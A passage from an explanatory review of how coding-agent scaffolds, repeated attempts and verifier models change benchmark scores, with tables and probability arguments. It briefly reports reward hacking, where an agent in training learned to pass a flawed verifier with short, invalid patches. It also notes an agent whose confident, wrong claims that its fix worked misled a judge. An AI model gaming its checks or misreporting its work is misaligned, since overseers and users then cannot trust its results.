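| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The success rates differ by 0 to 8 points, or at most four tasks. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40, although the agents took a similar number of turns. Goose's count looks too low, because with Qwen it averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, and an agent normally resends the whole record each turn. Vats and Golev mention differences in how the scaffolds count tokens as a possible cause. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also ran Goose and OpenCode with several models, on 26 tasks involving images, where OpenCode used at most about four times as many tokens as Goose.

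Other results are closer to a factor of two to four, which still matters to a user with limited machine-hours. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in all three scaffolds. Liu and Han found that a run of GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

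The lightest scaffold does not always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent sent the least text at the start of each step but used the most tokens overall, because it took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the record of the run grew with each step.

### When the model and the scaffold do not fit

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the jump from 19.3% to 71.2%. Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4% for the same comparison. Claw-SWE-Bench has 350 tasks from the SWE-bench family in eight groups of programming languages. It tests general-purpose scaffolds such as OpenClaw, which people mostly use for everyday assistance, so an adapter has to connect them to the grading system.

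Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with each of two adapters. With the bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists the lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing final line break can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software generated the patch. The share of unusable patches fell below 1.5%.

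Most of the gain came from this change in how the model submitted its work. With the bare adapter, the model solved 19.3% of tasks and only 30.9% of its patches were usable, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. If nearly all its patches had been usable and the same share correct, it would have scored about 61%, which would account for about 42 of the 52 points gained. This estimate is rough because the usable patches may have come disproportionately from easy tasks.

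In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) found similar problems with models that a private user could run. He tested four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters in five scaffolds. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 413.

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
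| Nemotron-Nano-3-30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

Nemotron and Gemma worked best in mini-swe-agent, but gpt-oss hardly worked in it at all. The scaffold reads the command from the visible part of the model's reply, and some gpt-oss replies contained only reasoning, so there was nothing to execute. Nemotron had a similar problem in Codex, where it took any action on only 155 of 412 tasks, compared with 406 in the DeepSeek Harness.

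Codex's instructions were to edit files with a tool called apply_patch, but that tool was missing from its tool list. After Codex rejected the first request, gpt-oss tried to call the missing tool again in 91.5% of runs and Qwen in 7.7%. Qwen usually switched to the command line. Gpt-oss often did too, but only after wasting steps.

Some failures were unrelated to the format. One task was to add a feature to samtools, a program for genetic data, but it was worded as a question. In Codex, gpt-oss answered with advice on how to use the program, and the run ended because the reply contained no action. SWE-agent, by contrast, adds an explicit instruction to change the code.

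If poor fit explains these gaps, they should shrink among runs that left a patch, and they do. Gemma acted on every task in both scaffolds, but it left 345 patches in mini-swe-agent (27.2% correct) and 195 in SWE-agent (25.1% correct). Nemotron left 152 patches in the DeepSeek Harness (22% correct) and 47 in Codex (28% correct). The patches came from different tasks, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the scaffolds differed most in how often the model left a patch.

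A careful user might avoid some of these losses, because Zarzycki gave the models generic names, which switched off any special handling a scaffold has for particular models. He collected the results for Gemma and for the DeepSeek Harness separately, under somewhat different conditions.

The problem gets worse with very small models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent left none of the required files. In 85 of those 127, the program exited normally, so a user who checked only the exit status would have thought the work was done. The share of runs with none of the required files ranged from 6% in Mingbird, a scaffold Wang and Huang built for small models, to 69% in mini-swe-agent.

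Wang and Huang designed both the winning scaffold and the tasks, so the size of Mingbird's lead may not hold elsewhere, but the empty runs are harder to dismiss. Before comparing scores, anyone setting up a small model can check for them by running a few tasks and counting how often the agent acts and leaves a result. Another scaffold could help a great deal if many runs come back empty, and probably less if few do.

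### Large gaps that a poor fit does not explain

This explanation would be true by definition if every low-scoring scaffold counted as "broken". Several studies report sizeable gaps even between scaffolds that let the models act and submit their work.

In the main experiment of Zheng and colleagues, every scaffold used the full adapter, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
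|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores across the seven scaffolds is about 10 points for GLM and DeepSeek, and 24 for Qwen. GenericAgent scores lowest with all three models, and Meta-Harness, an automatically modified version of it, scores second lowest. Without these two, the gap shrinks to 4.4 points for GLM, 5.6 for DeepSeek and 10.3 for Qwen.

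GenericAgent works, but it is designed to use few tokens. A full run with GLM cost $86 in GenericAgent and $389 in Hermes Agent, so part of the score gap may reflect a choice to spend less. Even so, a 10-point difference among five working scaffolds shows that the choice of scaffold can matter for a weaker model like Qwen.

These scores also show that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model only when the stronger model runs in a worse one. Qwen in its best scaffold scores 62.8%, almost the same as GLM in its worst, at 62.9%. GLM in its best scaffold beats DeepSeek in its worst. But Hermes Agent is the best scaffold for all three models, and when they all use it, GLM leads Qwen by 10.3 points and DeepSeek leads GLM by 8.6.

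In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) reports a 28-point gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark's middle difficulty level. The study tested five closed models in three scaffolds. One lets the model alternate between thinking and acting, another has it write a plan first, and the third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Starace published his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select a flattering result afterwards.

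The gap is 28 points if the analysis leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 if it counts them as failures. The fault caused most of Opus's incomplete attempts in the two scaffolds with planning, where about a fifth of attempts broke off. An analysis limited to questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once gave results close to the lower figure. Leaving out the faulty attempts is reasonable for judging a scaffold's design, but it can change the mix of questions.

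Some of the gap may also come from the tools, since the simple scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which could make a separate planning step more useful than usual. When faulty attempts count as failures, gaps for the other models at this level ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

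Scaffolds written for a particular kind of task can score higher than general ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared such scaffolds with a general one on two benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was usually cheaper.

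A user who repeats one kind of task could get some of this benefit, but a specialised scaffold can also be fitted too closely to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one scaffold from their analysis because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. They also found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

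Other large gaps mostly reflect too few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o scored 66.7% in one scaffold and 40.0% in another on simulated customer service. But the test had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the gap amounts to four tasks. Two equally good scaffolds would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. According to Liu and Han, even with 45 tasks, a researcher would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five.

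### Whether the model or the scaffold explains more

Some researchers calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, but their results conflict. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, however, the model explained nine times as much as the scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues analyzed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They converted each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove. They then predicted the converted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained 51.9% of the variation after a correction for the number of terms in the calculation. Adding the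 scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity.

This calculation measures value for money rather than raw ability. Stronger models tend to cost more, so accounting for cost can offset part of their advantage. A scaffold that reaches the same score with far fewer tokens counts as a large improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to reach.

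The size of the change also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Most of the comparisons use one general scaffold as the baseline for others written for a specific benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues point out that those other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

Dan and colleagues analyzed the variation in whether individual attempts succeeded. The task explained 31.7% of it, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and particular pairings of model and scaffold 0.4%. The other 65% was variation between runs. The model and scaffold shares are small mainly because tasks differ in difficulty and outcomes vary by chance. Excluding those two sources, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing for 11%.

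Even the model's larger share of the variation comes mostly from Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score within a point of each other when averaged over the three scaffolds. With only those two models in the study, the model's share would have been about 0.06% instead of 2.7%. Here too, saturation may hide a real difference between them.

Zheng and colleagues' results can show how much the selection of scaffolds and models matters in general. The table divides the variation among the average scores given earlier, first for all seven scaffolds and three models, then for two smaller selections.

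| Selection | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven scaffolds, all three models | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| Without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| All scaffolds, without Qwen 3.6-flash | 64% | 34% | 2% |

Leaving out the two weakest scaffolds cuts the scaffold's share to a third, while leaving out the weakest model nearly doubles it, even though the underlying scores stay the same. Researchers who compare models of similar strength and include a scaffold as bad as the bare adapter could easily conclude that the scaffold matters more than the model.

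The same caution applies to an often-repeated comparison in which the model explains 28.2% of the variation and the agent's architecture 0.6%. *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a blog post, attributes these figures to IBM's Exgentic benchmark, which ran five scaffolds in six environments. According to the post, the agents were general-purpose and faced unfamiliar tasks without specialised scaffolds or memories of earlier work. A small effect is plausible under those conditions, but second-hand figures are not enough to establish how much scaffolds matter in general.

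Comparing ranges has a similar weakness, since a larger selection tends to produce a wider range. Liu and Han cite results from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Even if scaffolds and models varied equally, the range across twelve models would be about 1.4 times as wide, on average, as the range across five scaffolds. The larger number of models therefore explains some of the difference, but far from all of it.

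*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Among scaffolds that appeared with several models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. These gaps do not measure what a user would gain by changing only the scaffold, because teams choose their models, tune their scaffolds to them and put in different amounts of effort.

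The largest leaderboard gaps also involve older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks. In a similar comparison by Guo and colleagues, its scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The newer models had less room to improve, but that only partly explains the narrower range, since the best scaffold failed 30% fewer tasks than the worst with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer ones. The newer models appeared in fewer scaffolds, though, which would also narrow the range.

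For a private user, the share of variation is less useful than the gain from a particular change of scaffold. That gain may be tens of points if the model rarely produces a usable result in its current scaffold. It is likely to be smaller if the current scaffold already works, and the user might then do better to switch to a stronger model if the hardware allows it.

### The same score from different tasks

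Two scaffolds can reach the same score by solving different tasks. In Zarzycki's experiment, Qwen solved 100 tasks in the DeepSeek Harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but it solved only 63 in both. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds, though the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If each scaffold were better at certain kinds of task, a user could switch to the other when one failed.

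Chance alone can produce much of this disagreement, however. If an agent solved every task with a probability of 82.1%, two runs in the same scaffold would disagree on about 29% of tasks, close to the 31% observed for Opus. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so two such runs would probably agree more often, but without a rerun it is impossible to say how much of the 31% comes from the scaffolds.

Liu and Han tested whether a scaffold's advantage on a task repeats, using two Qwen models on the 45 hard tasks. In 12 cases, one scaffold did better than the other in each of two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 of them, which is about what chance would produce, though 12 cases are few. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases.

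*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a statistical model of several benchmarks and reaches a different conclusion. It gives an 84% probability that the effect of scaffolds varies more from task to task than the effect of models does. How much the scaffold mattered also depended heavily on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under different scaffolds, CORE-Bench Hard scored 0.85 and the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web scored 0.15, although the estimate for Online Mind2Web is very uncertain.

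Scaffolds may therefore differ more in their strengths on some kinds of task, such as browsing, than on code repair. Testing whether switching scaffolds helps would require comparing one attempt in each of two scaffolds with two attempts in the same one. Otherwise, the benefit of trying again could be mistaken for a benefit of the second scaffold.

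## Repeated attempts and choosing the best one

A user can also run the agent several times on the same task, without changing the scaffold, and submit one of the results. The upper limit on what this can achieve is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The user gets best@k, the share for which the chosen attempt is correct, and this can be much lower. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, ran a 32-billion-parameter agent 32 times on every task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 60.1% of the tasks on average. At least one of the 32 attempts was correct for 79.8% of the tasks, but the attempt chosen using the most successful of four verifiers was correct for only 64.6%.

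### How quickly pass@k rises

An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on average would solve 94% of tasks at least once in eight independent attempts if all tasks were equally hard, but only 50% if it could never solve half of them.

Real tasks fall between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, averaged a 27% success rate per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of problems. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

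Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing attempts from Llama and Google's Gemma-7B added 1.6 points on MATH, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent. Agents show the same pattern, with 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified all failing on the same 26 of its 500 tasks.

Running a sample of tasks several times each shows how many the agent never solves. That number is a better guide to the value of retries than the average success rate.

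### Why a verifier puts a ceiling on retries

Let p again be the agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt, t the chance that a verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Suppose the user picks at random among the accepted attempts. Once k is large, the pick is correct with probability

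pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, however many attempts the agent makes. With a perfect verifier it would approach 100%.

For a smaller number of attempts, Iyengar multiplies this ceiling by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them, which is 1 − (1 − 0.41)^k in the example. This gives 27% for one attempt, 58% for four and 65% for eight, so most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. The figure for one attempt is below the agent's 30% success rate without a verifier because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct solution and leaves nothing to submit. Real coding agents showed the same loss on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering single attempts with a verifier reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A user can avoid this loss by submitting an attempt even when the verifier rejects them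 all.

False acceptances lower the ceiling more than false rejections do. Halving f from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 66% to 79%, while accepting every correct attempt but leaving f at 0.2 raises it only to 68%.

The ceiling also limits how far retries can make up for a weaker model. In the example, the weaker model with retries can outperform a single attempt by a model that solves 60% of tasks, but not one by a model that solves 70%. If the 60% model also gets retries and the same verifier, its ceiling is 87%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling cannot reduce the verifier's false-positive rate, so a weak model cannot match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, however many attempts it gets.

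Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong submissions carry a penalty. The table shows why, using an example where half the tasks are impossible (p = 0) and the rest have p = 0.6. The verifier is the same as before (t = 0.9, f = 0.2), and if it rejects every attempt, the user submits nothing.

| Attempts | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions |
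|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 24% |
| 4 | 43% | 36% |
| 8 | 44% | 48% |

Going from two attempts to eight raises correct submissions by about 6 points and wrong ones by about 25. On a task that the agent can't solve, each extra attempt only adds another chance for a wrong submission to pass the verifier. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is better to stop at two attempts.

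These calculations treat f as fixed, but it depends on which model wrote the attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Anyone who switches models therefore has to measure f again.

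The formula also assumes that the verifier only accepts or rejects attempts. Many verifiers instead score each attempt, and the user submits the one with the highest score. The ceiling is then the share of top-scoring attempts that are correct, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the highest-scoring attempt beat every fixed pass mark that Iyengar tried when there were at least two attempts.

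### Checking an attempt by running tests

The simplest verifier for code runs the project's existing tests. These catch patches that break something else, but they usually can't show that the bug is gone, because the project passed them while it still had the bug. Several patches often pass, so the scaffold needs another way to choose among them.

One option is to submit the most common answer, known as majority voting. This needs no extra model, but it fails when the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. On MATH, majority voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers levels off near 43%, while pass@k rises to 98%.

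Another option is to write new tests for the bug. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a separate agent to do this. It looks at the project's existing tests, then writes a script of ten new ones that cover different inputs and unusual cases. The scaffold keeps the patches that do best on the existing tests and ranks them by how many of the new tests they pass.

A 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt. When it made 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct on 64.4% of tasks, but using new tests to choose one attempt solved 43.7%. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of these tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Many didn't reproduce the bug, or contained errors that made them fail even on the correct solution. On a few tasks, up to a tenth of the tests passed an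 incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

Weak models are particularly bad at writing useful tests, as Tao and colleagues showed. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates two further problems. The tests may not distinguish right from wrong programs, or the rule for choosing a program may not make full use of the distinctions that the tests do make. The paper compared two rules on short Python exercises, with 50 programs per exercise. One picks the program that passes the most tests. The other, CodeT, also takes into account which programs and tests agree with each other. With the same programs and tests, CodeT scored 6.1 points higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. A user with a small model can get this improvement with almost no extra computation.

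### Checking an attempt by reading it

Attempts can also be judged without running anything. Jain and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on records of successful and failed runs to judge whether the agent had solved the task. Each attempt's score is the probability the model gives to "yes" relative to "no". Choosing among the same 26 attempts by this score reached 42.8%, about the same as choosing with the tests.

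Unlike a test count, the judge's score rarely produces ties. But the judge partly relies on what the agent wrote about its own work. When Jain and colleagues showed it only the final patch, the result fell to 37.6%. This reliance means a confident but wrong agent can mislead the judge. In one failed run that the judge accepted, it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

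A general language model can also act as a judge without special training, but its scores are often too coarse to tell attempts apart. Suppose it rates attempts from 1 to 20. It puts 60% probability on 15 and 40% on 20 for one attempt, and 60% on 15 and 40% on 10 for another. If it reports only the most likely score, both attempts get 15. The probability-weighted averages are 17 and 13, so the first attempt ranks higher.

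*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages over the scores a judge could give. On Terminal-Bench, ordinary scoring tied in 27% of comparisons. Averaging over 20 possible scores raised the judge's accuracy at choosing between a correct and a failed attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. In one pair, both attempts sped up a slow database query. The correct one waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the other never checked its query against the real database. The judge described this difference in hedged terms, and a single whole-number score can easily fail to reflect such a difference. The method works best with access to the judge's probabilities, which anyone who runs an open-weight model has.

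A private user doesn't need a closed model to judge agents' attempts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well models check agents' work against lists of requirements. On coding runs, the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came fourth and fifth, half a point apart. Even the best judge was 10.6 points short of a perfect score.

Asking several judges, or the same judge several times, helps only if the mistakes differ. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems and found that a third had been accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made no real difference on these problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority vote added 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

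### Combining tests with a judge

Tests and judges fail in different ways, so Jain and colleagues combined them:

1. The judge scores all the attempts, and the scaffold keeps only the highest-scoring ones.
2. The scaffold runs the existing tests and drops patches that do worse than the others.
3. It ranks the remaining patches by how many of the new tests they pass.
4. If patches tie, the judge's score decides.

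Combining tests with the judge reached 51.0%, compared with 43.7% for tests alone and 42.8% for the judge alone. Most of the improvement over the judge came from the existing tests, which raised the result to 47.4% before the scaffold used any new ones. The initial filtering step added 1.2 points, probably because it removes bad patches before misleading tests can raise their scores.

Extra tests can also be a better use of compute than extra attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually used much less compute.

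### A model that predicts the test report

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict test results without running the tests. The model reads a patch and the tests, writes a report of which tests would pass, and then gives a verdict. The scaffold asks for three predictions per attempt and submits the attempt with the best average. Choosing among eight attempts this way raised the paper's 32-billion-parameter agent from 55.0% to 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Two trained judges that chose among attempts by the same agent reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

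The 68.2% does not show what a user could achieve, because the predicting model receives the benchmark's hidden tests and the reference solution, which nobody has for an unsolved bug. The two judges' gain of about 4.5 points is more realistic. It is still uncertain, because the agent worked in a simulated environment, and the model that simulated the output of its commands also had the reference solution.

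The design makes more sense for training, where the answers are known and running thousands of programs is expensive. The model still classified only 75.4% of attempts correctly. It accepted 77.0% of the correct attempts, and its published error rates imply that it also accepted about 27% of the wrong ones. During training, an agent learned to exploit a less accurate version of the model by submitting short, invalid patches that it accepted.

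### How much of the possible gain verifiers capture

The last column of the table shows how far each verifier got from the score of a single attempt (0%) towards pass@k (100%).

*FunDM* (2026) tested a judge on 100 coding tasks, each with about eight recorded runs of the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B. Every task had both successful and failed runs, so the choice of run always mattered, and the gain in points is larger than it would be on an ordinary set of tasks. The GPT-5.5 figures, from Kwok and colleagues, are for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The other rows are for SWE-bench Verified.

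| Agent | Attempts | Single attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym 32B, hybrid | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| SWE-Hero 7B | 32 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% |
| SWE-Hero 14B | 32 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% |
| SWE-Hero 32B | 32 | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, selected tasks | 8 | 54.9% | 74% | 100% | 42% |
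| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

Ludwig and colleagues' SWE-Hero agents used judges that only read the attempts, and these captured 23% to 30% of the possible gain. Jain and colleagues' judge captured 28% on its own and 55% in a hybrid that also ran tests. Running code therefore seems to help more than switching judges, although the two studies also used different agents and numbers of attempts.

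The SWE-Hero figures slightly overstate what a user could expect, because each comes from the best of four judges, and a user would not know in advance which judge would do best. The best judge for the 14-billion-parameter agent was not the best for the other two agents. With the smallest agent, the weakest judge added only 2.9 points.

More attempts don't solve this problem. Ludwig and colleagues found that the gap between best@k and pass@k kept widening as k grew. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), when a trained judge called SWE-RM chose among eight attempts instead of four, the result rose from 66.2% to 67.6% with the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 62.2% to 61.6% with Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra.

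In the SWE-Hero results, the 7-billion-parameter agent with 32 attempts and a judge solved 57.9% of the tasks, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter agent in a single attempt. If their runs are equally long, the smaller agent needs about 16 times as much computing, not counting the judge. That would be worthwhile mainly for someone whose hardware can't hold the larger model. With a perfect verifier, the same 32 attempts would reach 76.0%, well above a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter agent.

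Newer and stronger agents have gained less from repeated attempts. Sun and colleagues list DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter agent from 2025, which rose from 42.2% to 59.0% with 16 attempts, and the later SWE-Lego, which rose from 52.6% to 58.8%. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that making three attempts and having the model check them added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version. These smaller gains do not show that retries have become less effective, because three attempts are far fewer than 16 and stronger agents have less room to improve. But a user of a current open-weight model should probably expect a gain of a few points on such benchmarks. Closed models benefit as well, with GPT-5.5 gaining 3.4 points.

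### Making each attempt cheaper

Ten attempts normally cost about ten times as much as one, even though they repeat much of the same work. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reduces this repetition by restarting from the middle of earlier runs.

The first attempt starts from scratch. Before each later attempt, the scaffold chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to start afresh or resume an old run. If it resumes one, it first discards runs whose final patch broke existing tests. It then favours points where the agent had read an unusual combination of files, and steps where the agent had written many paragraphs of reasoning, since these are likely to be important decisions. The scaffold restores the project to its state just before the chosen step, and the agent continues with a new action.

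Ding and Zhang chose a final patch by running the existing tests and taking a majority vote among the patches that passed. The table compares ten attempts of this kind with ten separate attempts, all using the open-weight model Devstral-Small-2.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Separate attempts | Cost per task | Reused runs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-swe-agent | 62.2% | $1.53 | 63.2% | $1.36 |
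| SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent | 63.2% | $1.54 | 65.0% | $1.36 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | $1.22 | 38.0% | $1.11 |

The savings of 9% to 12% are modest. The gains on Verified are five and nine tasks out of 500, which could be chance. The gain on the multilingual set is larger, at 21 tasks out of 300, but the score on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed with five attempts per task.

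Resuming a run may help most when fresh attempts all make the same mistake. For example, one bug report named message.py, and fresh attempts kept trying to fix the problem there. A resumed run looked at a less obvious file, utils.py, and found the cause.

A scaffold can also consider alternatives for single steps instead of repeating whole runs. The method in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) selects the few steps where a second opinion is likely to help, samples several possible actions and ranks them. With MiniMax-M2.7, it checked 3.4% of steps and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Nemotron 3.5 Super gained a similar amount from three full attempts, but that took much more computing. Checking every step cost far more than checking selected ones and did not consistently help.

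### Dividing a fixed budget

Someone with a fixed number of machine-hours has to decide how many attempts to make, which model to use, and how much of the time to use for checking. If the verifier only accepts or rejects attempts, they should stop at the first one it accepts, because a random pick from any accepted later would be no more likely to be correct.

In the earlier example with p = 0.3, the verifier first accepts an attempt after 2.4 tries on average. On a task that the agent can't solve, it accepts a wrong answer after five tries on average. Limiting attempts therefore saves compute and prevents some wrong submissions.

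Iyengar tested early stopping on programming-contest problems, using their public tests as the verifier. Early stopping used 5% to 25% less of the budget and solved about as many problems. Using the leftover budget on problems that were still unsolved raised the share solved by about half a percentage point.

Other choices depend on the model and the verifier, so Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a trial on tasks whose answers are known. The agent attempts each task repeatedly, typically 8 to 64 times. From the results, SPLIT estimates how much the success rate varies between tasks and how often the verifier errs. It then uses the formula to predict the outcome of each way of using the budget, and picks the best.

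On tasks outside the trial, the chosen plan came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The rule "always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model. Three attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model fit into the same budget and reached 36%. For agents on SWE-bench Verified, the best plan was to ignore the verifier with one attempt, use a low pass mark with two, and use a stricter one with four or more.

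These results come from published records of older models, with no more than 22 runs of the same agent per SWE-bench task. A user would also need solved tasks that resemble the new ones, such as a company's years of fixed bugs, which someone with a single unusual problem would not have. Retries also use budget that could instead let one attempt run longer.

### Where checking is free, and where a retry is impossible

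Retries are most valuable when checking takes almost no time or compute and is nearly always right, because best@k then approaches pass@k. Some coding tasks come with such a check, such as a script that triggers the bug, a thorough set of tests for code that the agent is rewriting, or a speed target. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify each attempt. Ordinary tests are less reliable, and on HumanEval they passed some wrong programs.

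Many security exercises also have a nearly perfect check for success. The organisers hide a secret string, called a flag, on the target machine, and an agent that submits the right string has almost certainly completed the exercise. Pass@k is therefore a fair measure of what an agent with k attempts can do on these exercises, while on SWE-bench it overstates what a user would get. A model with a 30% chance of completing each exercise on a single attempt would complete about 94% of them with eight independent attempts at each.

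Research summaries, new features without tests and choices between two designs have no comparable check, so the user has to rely on a judge model or read the results. Reading eight long reports may take more time than the agent saved.

Retries also require that failed attempts do no harm. A coding agent only proposes a change, so a user can run eight attempts on eight copies of a project and discard seven. Ding and Zhang's scaffold can rewind a run because agents mostly edit files, which are easy to restore. When an agent has changed something outside the project, for example by installing software, it repeats the earlier actions instead.

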